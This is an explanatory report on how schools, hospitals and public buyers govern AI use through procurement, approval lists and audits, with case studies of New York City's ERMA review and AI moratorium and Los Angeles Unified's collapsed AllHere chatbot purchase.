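# Schools, Employers, Hospitals and Public Buyers as Overseers of AI

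## Who these institutions are and how they control AI use

School districts, hospitals, employers and public purchasing offices decide much of how people use artificial intelligence (AI) in their daily lives. A hospital can refuse to switch on a diagnostic program, for example, and a city can let a software contract lapse. Each is an institutional intermediary, meaning an organisation that decides whether and how the people under its authority may use an AI system, but neither builds nor regulates the system. Judging software is not the main purpose of these organisations, so the work usually falls to people with other jobs. Much of it happens in procurement, the formal process of choosing, contracting for and renewing what an organisation buys.

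### From the developer to the classroom

A lesson-planning assistant, for example, is a chatbot that drafts worksheets and quizzes for teachers. A developer trains the underlying language model. A vendor pays for access to that model and builds a product around it. "Vendor" here means a company that sells or supplies an AI product to an institution, whether or not it built the underlying model. A school district buys the product, and a teacher types in a request.

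The developer decides first, and can decline to supply the vendor or forbid some uses in its terms. The vendor can then reject a model it finds unsuitable for schools. The district can refuse to buy the assistant, or buy it for teachers only. Even if all of them agree, a teacher can choose not to use it. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about the decision whether to use AI. They traced it to the professional's background and view of the AI, the consequences the professional would face, and the perceived effects on other people.

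The parties along this chain see very different amounts of it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that no single actor controls the whole pipeline, so each depends on what the others pass along. In a case the paper works through, a company must explain every prediction its product makes but cannot probe the models it bought as it could probe its own. It has to build its explanation from its suppliers' explanations, which makes the result less and less dependable. System prompts cause a similar difficulty. These are standing instructions that developers and vendors use to steer a chatbot, and the model receives them along with the user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in the chain can add its own, and that deployers and users will often not know about the others'. The district in the example can read the teacher's request and the finished worksheet, but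 may know nothing of the instructions that shaped it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues. An actor sees little beyond the parties it has contracts with, which for the district usually means the vendor.

Sometimes the district gets no chance to review an AI tool. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that vendors control, subscriptions, charitable donations and cheap purchases that fall outside oversight all bring AI into public bodies without triggering a review. AI may also arrive as an embedded feature, added to software the institution has already approved, such as a search engine or word processor. If the lesson assistant had been added to the district's word processor, the district might have had no purchase to refuse.

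Lawyers and engineers call an organisation that puts someone else's AI system to use a deployer, and some laws place duties on deployers by that name. The school district is one. It differs from a regulator in that its authority covers its own staff and pupils and, through the contract, its own vendor; a company it turns away can sell to the next district. It also differs from a paid auditor, who delivers an opinion for a fee and moves on, and whom the law seldom holds to account, a gap that *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) urges courts and enforcers to close. The district has to live with the tool. (The term has other uses: Nadesan (2023), in *Friction and AI Governance*, applies "institutional intermediaries" to civil-society groups that help people take part in governance.)

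### Five instruments

Institutions control AI use with a few instruments, listed below in roughly the order they are used, although a careful hospital will test a product before it signs anything.

An approval list records the AI tools an institution's members may use, often with conditions on purpose, data or age. The lesson assistant might be approved for drafting worksheets but not for marking. At this stage the reviewer works mostly from documents. These include model cards, in which developers give a structured description of a model's purpose, training data, tests and known limits, and the GovAI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe their products to public buyers. According to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public-sector organisations use the FactSheet, and governments choosing AI systems rely largely on what vendors tell them. Vendors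 decide how much to disclose on the form. Approval can therefore mean little more than that a reviewer read the vendor's account and found nothing alarming.

A usage policy sets rules for the people who use AI tools. It might forbid teachers from pasting in a pupil's medical details, or require them to check each worksheet before handing it out. Such a policy is easy to write but works only as far as people follow it. It also has to deal with staff, students or clinicians using AI tools without the institution's approval, which is often called "shadow AI".

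Contract terms bind the vendor. They can govern where the vendor stores data, whether it may train models on that data, and whether it must give notice before replacing the underlying model. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a paper on AI in hiring, recommends that vendors disclose when they sign a contract whether they share applicants' data with outside services, and update the disclosure when their practices change. Whether a buyer gets such a clause depends on its leverage, meaning its power to make a vendor change a product or contract by threatening not to buy or renew. Many buyers have little leverage. *Fairness Theatre* describes purchasers who lack the capacity to negotiate with large technology firms, and vendors who cite trade secrets when anyone asks about their algorithms or training data.

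Local validation means testing a model on the institution's own data, patients or tasks instead of relying on the vendor's figures. Those figures describe performance on the cases the vendor tested, so a hospital with older patients or a district with many pupils new to English may get different results. The test for the lesson assistant could be modest, with a dozen teachers running it on next month's curriculum and counting the errors. To test a model that predicts illness, the hospital needs past records with known outcomes and someone who can do the statistics.

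Monitoring means checking a system's performance and use after the institution has approved and deployed it. It matters because products change after approval, but the accountability horizon limits what it can achieve. *Position is Power* explains that if a model begins to show bias against some group, the organisation using it cannot determine whether the cause is its own prompts, prompts added earlier in the chain, or the interaction between them. The institution can notice the fault and switch the tool off, but it may be unable to repair it. Monitoring is harder still with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software, files and accounts, with little human input between steps. A teacher can read a worksheet before any pupil sees it, but an agent may have changed a hundred files before anybody looks.

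### Gatekeepers

Legal scholars developed much of the theory of such checks long before chatbots, when writing about accountants and lawyers. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not commit or chiefly profit from misconduct but could have prevented it. The article focuses on one form of this, gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts, for example, may stop a fraud that needs the signature. The article also uses employers as an example, because American legislators were then considering penalties for those who hired immigrants without the right to work.

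*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes in full Kraakman's four conditions for compelling anyone to act as a gatekeeper. There must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. Private incentives to stop it must be missing or too weak. The gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of the wrongdoers' preferences and "market alternatives". Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered harm to innocent third parties, since a duty to police people can damage a gatekeeper's other relationships.

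According to Zittrain, Kraakman also distinguished several gatekeeper roles. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches a client's conduct more closely over a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. An institution acts as a bouncer when it uses an approval list and as a chaperone when it monitors AI use. Monitoring requires far more knowledge. Few of the instruments above involve whistleblowing, though lawyers have proposed entire schemes based on it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a plan by Gadinis and Mangels under which gatekeepers would report suspected wrongdoing to regulators but have no further duty to disrupt it. The equivalent for AI would be a hospital that reports a faulty product to an authority that can warn other hospitals.

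Kraakman's conditions fit AI imperfectly. He wrote about wrongdoers, but a teacher using a chatbot is normally just planning lessons, and the vendor may sincerely believe in its product. The harm to be prevented is often an error or data leak that nobody intended, so the costs to innocent people matter more than they do in securities fraud. Kraakman was also asking when the law should compel gatekeeping, while many institutions restrict AI when no law requires it. His conditions are still a useful guide to when a private check is likely to work.

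The point about market alternatives is the most troublesome of them. A fraudster turned away by one accountant can look for a more pliable one, so gatekeeping works only if all accountants refuse. A student whose school refuses access to an AI tool can get around the refusal more easily, by opening a personal account on a phone and using a mobile connection that the school does not run. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) gives an example from Fontys ICT, a Dutch school of computing. Its only sanctioned tool was Microsoft's Copilot, which people there judged weaker than the commercial tools students already knew. The result was a patchwork of individual subscriptions. The school did not know where these services processed data or how long they kept it, and teachers could not verify which tools had been used in students' submitted work. Fontys is one school describing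 its own reasons for building an alternative, so its example cannot show how common the pattern is, but it does show how an approval list can fail even when every tool on it is sound.

Zittrain described a related loss of control on the internet of the early 2000s, when file-sharing programs removed the central services that courts had been able to hold responsible and shut down. When someone uses a chatbot through a personal account, the institution loses control, but the company that runs the chatbot can still enforce its own limits. An institution's refusal is most effective when a tool needs something that only the institution can provide. For example, software that reads a hospital's patient records needs the hospital's permission to connect to them, so a nurse cannot get around a refusal with a personal subscription.

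### Regulator, intermediary and target

A later model adds the regulator to Kraakman's gatekeeper and wrongdoer. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) starts from the usual view of regulation, in which a rule-maker regulates a rule-taker, and puts a third party between them. The regulator (R) acts through an intermediary (I) on a target (T), so R → T becomes R → I → T. An intermediary is any actor that works directly or indirectly with a regulator to affect the target's behaviour. Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack themselves, which may be operational capacity, such as access to the target, or expertise, independence or legitimacy. Intermediaries also learn where a rule is unclear or does not suit local conditions, and can tell the regulator.

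Suppose a state law protects pupils' data. The legislature is the regulator, the vendor of the lesson assistant is the target, and the school district, which writes the law's requirements into the vendor's contract, is the intermediary. Teachers are also a target, and the district makes its own rules for them. The model allows for this, since an intermediary that interprets and adapts rules can become a secondary regulator. The model is less useful when a district bans a chatbot without any public rule behind the ban, because the article leaves out intermediaries that operate in unregulated settings. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) applies the model to AI differently and proposes private regulators whose business would be supervision, whereas a hospital's business is treating patients. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) observes that the accountants and lawyers Kraakman discusses, like hospitals, exist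 mainly to sell services and not to detect misconduct.

Abbott and Levi-Faur also describe how intermediaries fail. A target may capture, or come to dominate, an intermediary, and the danger is greatest when the target pays the intermediary's fees. An AI deployer has an advantage over an auditor because the deployer pays the vendor. A free trial or a donated licence weakens that advantage. Abbott and Levi-Faur add that inspection firms prefer document audits to field audits because they cost less and are easier to do consistently. An overworked purchasing office has the same reasons to prefer a completed form to a test.

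### Five questions for any check

These theories yield five questions to ask of any institution's control over AI.

1. Does the institution have the information? Kraakman's gatekeeper must be able to detect the problem at reasonable cost, and a buyer that knows only what the vendor chose to disclose may not be able to.
2. Can it test? A vendor's document can be honest and still describe other people's patients or pupils. Testing takes data, staff and access to the product, and a contract can withhold the access.
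3. Can it refuse? Withholding cooperation is the gatekeeper's whole power. A buyer has lost most of it if no other product will do, or if the AI came inside software that it cannot do without.
4. Does it bear the harm? This is the matter of incentives. When an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant bears the loss and the employer may never hear of the mistake. Legal duties on deployers are one way to supply the missing motive.
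5. Does it know what is used after approval? The phone in the student's pocket makes this a separate question, and so does the vendor's next update.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a hospital might test a model thoroughly but not know that half its doctors use a different one.

### The case for this layer and the case against it

One argument for relying on institutions is that they know their own circumstances, as a school district knows its curriculum and pupils, while a regulator writes one rule for every school. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes two public-sector projects in which the main question was whether the surrounding institution could collect the right data, send results to qualified people and keep the system going. In one of them, the model was ready, but the project still held back a faster rollout because the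 training data covered too few of the settings in which its intended users lived. Published test scores would not have revealed that problem to an outsider. Institutions can also act faster than a legislature, which may need years to agree on a definition, whereas a district can take a product off its list in an afternoon. A public body has to follow its own procurement rules, but it can refuse to sign on suspicion alone, without proving that a vendor broke the law.

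But these institutions are not equally able to oversee AI. A large hospital system may employ statisticians and a rural district may have one technology officer, yet both deal with the same vendors. *Fairness Theatre* finds that many public agencies turn to vendors because they lack technical staff, which leaves them badly placed to judge what they have bought. A more serious objection is that responsibility passes to whoever is least able to carry it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that the organisation the law regulates must manage risks that suppliers built into the system, and may not know that those risks exist. The paper on supply chain dependencies warns that in hiring, every party can claim compliance while the combined system discriminates. Abbott and Levi-Faur add that a regulator may bring in an intermediary merely to create an illusion of action. *Regulating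 autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the regulated organisation primarily responsible and assign shares of responsibility to the others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The school district would then still be responsible for giving its teachers the lesson assistant, while the companies that wrote the assistant's hidden instructions would be responsible for those instructions.

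## New York City schools: an approval list that checks privacy

New York City Public Schools is the largest school district in the United States, with nearly 900,000 students in about 1,600 schools. A central office cannot watch that many classrooms, so the district relies on reviewing software before schools use it. Before a school may use outside software that handles students' personal data, the vendor must pass a review known as ERMA, named after the Enterprise Request Management Application, the online system where schools file their requests. The district built the review for all kinds of software, and it was the main way the district checked AI tools when parents began asking about them.

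### From request to approval

A teacher who wants to try an AI writing coach with a tenth-grade class first looks it up in the district's Ed Tech Portal, using a staff account. The product may be approved only for some ages, as the local news site Gothamist reported. If it is not listed, the teacher has to ask someone more senior to request a review. The NYC Department of Education's *Data Privacy and Security Compliance Process* lets only principals, superintendents and central executives submit requests, though a staff page from New York City Public Schools (2025) also includes a school's designated contact person. The class may not use the product during the review.

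The request triggers up to three checks. The vendor signs an agreement on how it will handle personal data. It also completes a security questionnaire within 30 days, and the district's technology division assesses the answers and follows up on them. If the product runs in the cloud, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation reviews how it manages data and who can get access. In the district's description, these technical offices do the assessing, and curriculum specialists have no part in it. The district's AI guidance divides the same process into ten steps, according to *New guidance released on what AI can and can not do* (Fordham, 2026).

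Much of the written agreement comes from New York Education Law 2-d, a 2014 state student privacy law. It prohibits the sale or commercial use of student data and requires encryption in transit and in storage, according to *Are You at Risk?* by the law firm Tully Legal. The vendor must list the data fields its product needs and attach a privacy and security plan that covers staff training, subcontractors, breach response, and what happens to the data when the contract ends. The vendor also answers questions for parents, and the district posts the answers online. If the vendor causes a breach, it pays to notify families. The state's chief privacy officer can also impose civil penalties, according to the *Parent FAQ* of CA BOCES, a regional education service in New York State.

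In 2023, New York City school officials added steps to the approval process and began to enforce it more strictly, according to Chalkbeat, a news site that covers public schools. One technology teacher said schools had largely been on an honour system until then. The district has since disabled Google sign-in on platforms without approval, so teachers cannot use school Google accounts to bring a class onto them. A review can take months, and a small company may find it expensive.

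Accounts differ on whether free tools must go through the process. Chalkbeat reported in March 2026 that ERMA applied only to contracts for AI tools and that free ones did not need the same vetting. The district's own description of the process covers vendors without contracts and products that cost nothing. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because access to personal data triggers the review. A free chatbot could be exempt on paper if nobody is supposed to enter students' names, even if students type in their names every day. The only safeguard would then be the district's guidance, which forbids entering personal student information into unapproved AI tools.

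Parents have a harder time looking anything up because the portal requires a staff login. The NYC Department of Education publishes vendors' answers about privacy, but warns that this is not a list of approved vendors because some of the agreements have expired or ended. Members of the schools chancellor's AI working group asked which AI products schools were using. Officials refused to say, citing non-disclosure agreements with vendors, according to Student Privacy Matters' *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026), a critique from a parents' campaign. Officials later promised a public list of approved AI tools, Government Technology reported.

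### What approval leaves out

In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, which sets out the policy for the 2026–27 school year, schools chancellor Kamar Samuels acknowledges that ERMA covers data privacy and security but not algorithmic bias, equity impact or instructional effectiveness. The writing coach can therefore appear in the portal as approved even though nobody in the review has checked whether it misjudges the prose of students still learning English, helps struggling students less than strong ones, or improves anyone's writing.

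The district has known about this gap since at least March 2026. When it published its AI guidance that month, Chalkbeat reported that the district expected to add ways of reviewing bias and effectiveness in a final version in June. The chancellor's policy for the following school year still describes the wider evaluation as something the district is "committed to building". Leonie Haimson, a privacy campaigner who sat on the AI working group, writes in *Statement on the NYS Comptroller's audit* (2026), on the blog NYC Public School Parents, that members proposed independent privacy assessments, security audits and tests for algorithmic bias for any educational product using AI. She says the district rejected all of these proposals.

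Critics also think ERMA does its own narrower job badly. It involves more than the box-ticking by vendors that Student Privacy Matters describes, since the security team follows up on the questionnaire and the city reviews the product's architecture. But most of the evidence comes from the vendor, and vendors' assurances have proved unreliable before. In the 2021–22 school year, a breach at Illuminate, an online grading platform, exposed the data of about 820,000 current and former students. Haimson says that the company's privacy agreement contained hints that it did not always encrypt data, as the law requires, and that the district posted the agreement only after the breach. If so, a careful reader could have caught the problem from the paperwork. The breach happened before the process was tightened in 2023, so it is weak evidence of how well the current process works.

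In December 2024 hackers took student records from PowerSchool, whose software many American schools use to keep them. Haimson reports that in the agreement still posted, PowerSchool promises to meet privacy requirements only where this is "commercially reasonable", and that city schools may go on using as many as 16 of its other products. Haimson asked the district to cancel its contracts with the company and got no answer. With 900,000 students, New York has about as much leverage as a school district can have, but using it would have meant replacing products including a college-advice program that many of its high schools depend on.

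A coalition campaigning for an AI moratorium makes a more serious charge. In Student Privacy Matters' *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance*, it cites the privacy policies of some AI products used in the schools as evidence that student information is being mined to improve those products. State law and the district's guidance both forbid this. If ERMA approved the products, its review failed at its basic purpose. But teachers may have started using them without approval, in which case the products were never reviewed. Finding out which happened would require knowing what each school was using.

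### The Comptroller's audit

The district did not know this either, according to Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller. His office's audit of student data, dated April 2026, covers March 2020 to September 2025. The auditors compared the district's policies with a federal cybersecurity framework that the state applies to schools, reviewed its data breach reports, and surveyed schools about the systems they used. The same offices and approval process handle AI tools, so the findings matter for AI even though the audit was not about it.

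Chalkbeat's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026) reports that after the PowerSchool breach, the district had no central record of which schools used which programs, so officials had to contact schools one by one to find out who was affected. They eventually confirmed four schools, with more than 3,000 students and 317 staff. Haimson, who followed the case closely, writes that a state official was able to name the four schools on February 3, 2025, that the district confirmed the theft internally on March 7, and that letters to families went out around the start of April. With an up-to-date list of software by school, the district could have identified the affected schools on the first day.

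The survey suggests how many applications such a list might have to cover. Auditors asked schools whether they used electronic reporting systems other than the two central ones, and 218 of the 528 schools that responded, about two-fifths, said they did. Chalkbeat's report gives the number of applications as "at least 70". The wording is ambiguous, but this is far more likely to be the total across those schools than the number each one used, since few schools would need 70 ways of keeping records. A combined total also fits the auditors' conclusion that usage was "decentralized and uncoordinated". Only a third of the district's schools responded, and the question was about record-keeping, so these figures don't show how much classroom software schools use, let alone how many AI tools.

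The auditors also examined 141 data incidents that the district had reported to the State Education Department between January 2023 and February 2025. Some involved vendors and others the district's own systems, and Government Technology reports that they included inadvertent releases as well as breaches, so not all of them were failures of vetting. According to Tully Legal, the district was late in reporting 67 of the 141 to the state, which allows ten days, and late in notifying families in 16 cases, where the limit is 60 days. The delays ranged from one day to 460 days. Officials blamed time-consuming investigations by third parties. The auditors also found that the district had no written policy for classifying data by sensitivity, and that only 117,763 of its 161,337 employees had completed the annual privacy training in 2024. They did not find a direct violation of the federal student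 privacy law.

The district accepted most of the recommendations but objected to the claim that it lacked central oversight. It replied that schools vet vendors through a centralised process, and that this ensures they use only approved products. The auditors answered that they did not object to the vetting, but that even with it, the district did not know which schools were using which systems, or whether those systems held sensitive data.

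The auditors have the better of this exchange. ERMA can establish that a product is fit to hold student data, but the portal cannot show whether three schools use it or three hundred, or whether a school has quietly adopted something else. The district also told the auditors that it was able to determine which applications a given school used. Haimson sets against this an email of April 28, 2026, in which its privacy office told a parent that there was "no Central list of every educational technology tool". Both statements can be true, since an office that can telephone every principal is able to find out. After a breach, though, that takes weeks, and it depends on the principal knowing. The district has agreed to create a process for tracking the programs each school uses, and the Comptroller's office will check its progress after a year. (DiNapoli's office found the same gap elsewhere in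 the city government, which City & State (2026) reported still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools.)

### From guidance to moratorium

While the district reviewed products one by one for privacy, it was also trying to decide what it wanted AI for. It had banned ChatGPT in 2023 but soon lifted the ban. In December 2024 it withdrew a proposed contract for an AI reading tutor, but such tutors still reached its schools. Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist with a son in a city school, writes in The Third Hemisphere's *Schools Don't Need an AI Plan. They Need a Teacher Support Plan* that he learned his son was using one, called Amira, only from a remark over dinner.

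New York City Public Schools (2026) released its first general rules on March 24, 2026, in guidance that sorted uses into green, yellow and red. Green uses included brainstorming lesson plans, scheduling and drafting routine messages. Yellow uses included translating material, adapting it for students with disabilities and looking for trends in student data. A trained person had to check the results of yellow uses before they reached students. Red uses were forbidden, and included grading, discipline, counselling, behavioural monitoring and writing special education plans, which set out the support a disabled student will get. A teacher had to satisfy both this usage policy and ERMA.

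The guidance left some of the hardest questions open, including whether students could use AI for homework or bring their own chatbot accounts. Student Privacy Matters complained that most uses fell under yellow, which left teachers to rely on their own judgement. Supporters considered the guidance a sensible start. Samuels argued that AI could save teachers time to spend with students, and Michael Mulgrew, the president of the teachers' union, said school communities wanted "common-sense guardrails".

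Many parents wanted more than guardrails. A petition for a two-year pause had gathered about 1,500 signatures, and several of the city's parent-led education councils had passed resolutions for a moratorium. Kelly Clancy, the founder of Parents for AI Caution, told Chalkbeat that the city should have to show why AI was better for children than an ordinary classroom, not merely that it had reduced the harm. Others distrusted the process because the district's outside advisory council included Google, OpenAI and other companies that hoped to sell to the district. In April, political allies of the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, joined a rally outside City Hall. One of them, former city comptroller Brad Lander, likened AI schoolwork to having a robot go to the gym for you (Politico, *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*, 2026). The district postponed a planned high school with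 an AI focus after community opposition, and the Comptroller's audit followed.

Mayor Mamdani had defended the guidance in March. On September 2, he and the chancellor announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content and that students use directly. It covers the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), this affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students the same month.

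The exceptions are wide. Disabled students keep any assistive technology that their formal support plans call for, and the law requires the district to provide it. Students learning English keep the tools they need. High school students in career courses may use the AI tools of their trade with a teacher supervising. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI if the tool has ERMA approval and they avoid the red uses.

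The city had largely adopted Clancy's argument, at least for younger children. The moratorium keeps a tool out of classrooms unless officials justify letting it in, whereas ERMA alone kept a tool out only if reviewers found a problem with how it handled data. Supporters defended the change as ordinary prudence with children. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle school teacher, said schools had taken too long to respond to smartphones and social media, and Mamdani rejected the technology industry's claim that AI in early education was inevitable. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, an industry group, praised the mayor for listening to all sides but wanted high school students to get more than an hour a week with AI career tools.

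Requarth had made a different objection to the March guidance, which also applies to the moratorium. Students can use AI on their phones to do their homework, however thoroughly the district vets vendors. The district had listed AI use at home among the things it could not govern. Requarth accepts that but thinks the district drew the wrong conclusion, because it does control assignments and assessments and could redesign them now that a take-home essay no longer proves that a student can write. For every dollar the district spends on procuring AI, Requarth would have it spend another on helping teachers do this. Requarth likes the idea of school as a walled garden, and the moratorium does keep AI out of younger children's lessons, but it doesn't stop students from using AI to write essays at home.

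Enforcing the new policy also requires the missing inventory. To keep generative AI away from younger students, a principal has to know which of the school's programs contain it, including those whose vendors added a chatbot after the district approved them. Haimson mentions one such case, an AI assistant called PowerBuddy in the college-advice program. The district says it has set up a review to keep purchases in line with the policy, and it now bars staff from accepting free software that would otherwise cost money, which blocks one way around the review. Neither step identifies the programs already in use in 1,600 schools.

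### Five tools for high schools

The district approved five pilots for grades nine to twelve. They may involve at most 50,000 students in general education classes, and no more than five classes in any one school. Each student can take part in only one pilot, and the time limits are also tight.

| Tool | What students do with it | Planned use per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read texts closely and back up claims with evidence, in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
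| Edia | Work through maths problems with coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise on texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use small applications made for one assignment and examine the output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI solution to a local problem over a semester | One class period a week |

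According to Samuels, a tool had to pass ERMA to be chosen. The district also looked for tools that help with writing or maths while students do their own thinking, that teach teachers to build AI tools for their own classes, or that support project work. An outsider could in principle check whether a tool has ERMA approval. The other criteria describe what a tool is designed to do, which is a weak guide to how students will use it. None of the criteria Samuels lists requires evidence that students learned more with the tool than they would have without it.

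The district's omission is understandable, because nobody can simply look up whether a tool works. A study might show that students enjoyed a tool or that their scores rose while they used it. But scores tend to rise over a school year anyway, and teachers who volunteer to try new software may be better or keener than those who do not. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers need a similar group of students who went without it, preferably chosen at random. Even 52 good studies provide little evidence about any one tool when they are spread across ages, subjects and products, and a vendor may have replaced the model inside its product by the time a study appears.

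Another difficulty with an approval list is that a tool's effect likely depends on how students use it. One would expect them to learn more when AI gives them explanations or practice than when it does the work for them. The same chatbot can do either, depending on what the student asks and what the teacher allows. So a reviewer who wanted to record in the portal that a product "works" would usually have to add conditions on how classes use it, and someone would have to check that classes followed them. The district's preference for tools that leave the thinking to students rests on the same expectation. The expectation is reasonable, and the short weekly sessions limit what the city loses if it is wrong.

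The Mayor's Office has promised to go much further, with an "exhaustive review" of every technology tool in the schools. The district would bar any tool it found was not "mission-critical to learning". The criteria include prior research and evidence of instructional impact, and the district will have to decide what counts. If it insisted on studies with a proper comparison group, it might have to remove much of its software, AI or not. Accepting the vendors' own studies would mean relying on their word about teaching, as the district has done about encryption.

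The pilots could supply some of the missing evidence. Fifty thousand students are enough to detect quite small effects if the district compares them with similar classes that did not get the tools. It could do so fairly cheaply by drawing lots among the schools that apply. But it has announced that it will consider each application case by case and is developing a "limited evaluation plan". Schools that apply are likely to differ from those that do not, and fifteen minutes a week may have little effect on test scores. The coalition of parents, teachers, students and experts that will advise on what comes next must deliver its recommendations in April 2027, before the pilots' first school year ends.

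## Los Angeles schools: a failed chatbot purchase and a block on student AI

New York's review concentrates on how a vendor handles data, but a district also needs to know whether the vendor can build what it promises and stay in business. The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the country, hired a start-up called AllHere to build a chatbot for all of its students. The company collapsed in 2024, three months after the launch. Two years later the district blocked students from generative AI altogether.

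### The purchase of Ed

The chatbot, called Ed, appeared as an animated sun on a web portal that combined students' records, assignments, grades and mental health referrals. It was meant to let families ask a question instead of searching through links. When the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, presented Ed in March 2024, he said it would detect that a student was falling behind in reading and offer the right help with one click.

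The working product was more modest. It answered only questions it recognised and might answer others with "Ask your teacher", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). AllHere supplied human moderators to oversee it. Dan Chang, a maths teacher then running for the school board, said in Chapman's *LA Unified faces criticism after collapse of splashy AI tool "Ed"* (2024) that it mostly gave parents general information they could find elsewhere on the district's website. Carvalho had announced a pilot with 55,000 students in 101 schools, but the district later said it involved a small number of schools, each with a sample of students and parents. The district refused to say how many people had used Ed or how well it performed, according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024).

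The school board had approved the contract in June 2023, for up to about $6 million over five years. The district says it held a competitive tender because no company sold what it wanted ready-made. LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails* names the three firms the district considered: AllHere, Afirma and Kokomo 24/7. A spokesperson said AllHere won because it best matched the district's vision and was "an established educational technology company", as Keierleber (2024) reported in *The key investors who once touted L.A. Schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*. That description was generous, since AllHere was founded in 2016 and its main product had been a service that texted parents to reduce absences.

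It is less clear how AllHere and the district first came together. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) describes a calendar invitation for district officials to meet AllHere's chief executive and a sales consultant on January 18, 2023, five months before the board's vote. The consultant was an old associate of Carvalho's and later claimed a disputed $630,000 commission on the deal. The reporters could not confirm that the meeting took place, and Carvalho says he had no role in choosing AllHere. LAUSD's *Cone of Silence* rule forbids bidders to contact officials about a contract from the day the district announces the tender until it publishes its recommendation, so it does not cover earlier conversations. Those conversations can be innocent, since a buyer has to find out what the market offers, but they can also let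 one company influence the tender's requirements.

On June 14, 2024, AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district soon learned that the chief executive had left. The district said it switched the chatbot off that day because no one remained at the company to supervise it. The district had paid about $3 million by then, and it stopped payment on a pending invoice. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September.

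### What people have alleged and what anyone has established

Chris Whiteley, a senior software engineering director whom AllHere had laid off in April 2024, had already warned the district about its handling of student data. He told Keierleber (*Whistleblower*, 2024) that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt it sent to the language model, even when the question did not require it. A user who typed "Hello" received the student's grades and progress towards graduation. If a mother asked about one child's timetable, he said, the system processed data on all her children. He also said that outside companies logged the data and that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad.

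Whiteley gave the education news site The 74 source code that outlined the processing on foreign servers, which gives that part of his account some support beyond his word. Carvalho said AllHere denied the allegations. The contract barred the company from storing student data outside the United States without written consent, and a district official said the conduct Whiteley described would breach it.

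The district's inspector general interviewed Whiteley on July 2, 2024, the day after The 74 published his claims. The office's reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere. Carvalho also promised a task force and expected it to finish in about three months, but 19 months later Keierleber and Moore found no sign of its conclusions. No investigator has publicly confirmed or rejected Whiteley's account.

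In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The alleged victims are the company's investors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, she told them in 2021 that AllHere had taken in about $3.7 million the year before, when the true figure was about $11,000. Prosecutors also say she listed the New York City and Atlanta school systems as customers when neither had a contract. She pleaded not guilty, and the charges remain unproven. As of March 2026 the court file showed no activity since a postponement in September 2025.

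On February 25, 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters. Officials have not said what they are investigating, and they had not accused him of anything when *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm* appeared (Ding and Watson, 2026). Press reports that connect the searches to AllHere rely on unnamed sources. Carvalho, who denies wrongdoing, resigned on June 21. Prosecutors had not charged him by then, according to *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026).

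### Which purchasing checks would have helped

After the collapse, a spokesperson said that the district was "not made aware of any red flags" about AllHere's solvency. A buyer of a $6 million system should look for them itself, though a routine request for accounts might well not have revealed the problem. If the indictment is right, Smith-Griffin deceived investors who had far more reason to check than a school district, partly by sending false figures from an email account she had set up in the name of the company's financial consultant. The investors and an outside accountant found the discrepancy by accident. Accounts sent directly by an independent auditor would have been harder to fake. Even honest accounts would presumably have shown a small company dependent on investors' money, which is a reason to plan for its failure.

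References are easier to check. One call to New York would have exposed the false customer list that prosecutors describe, although there is no public evidence that AllHere showed Los Angeles the same list. A call to a real customer, though, might have been falsely reassuring. Miami-Dade's schools, which Carvalho had led before moving to Los Angeles, gave AllHere a contract in October 2022. An administrator there later said that the chatbot had been working, with more than 3,000 users, until the company folded.

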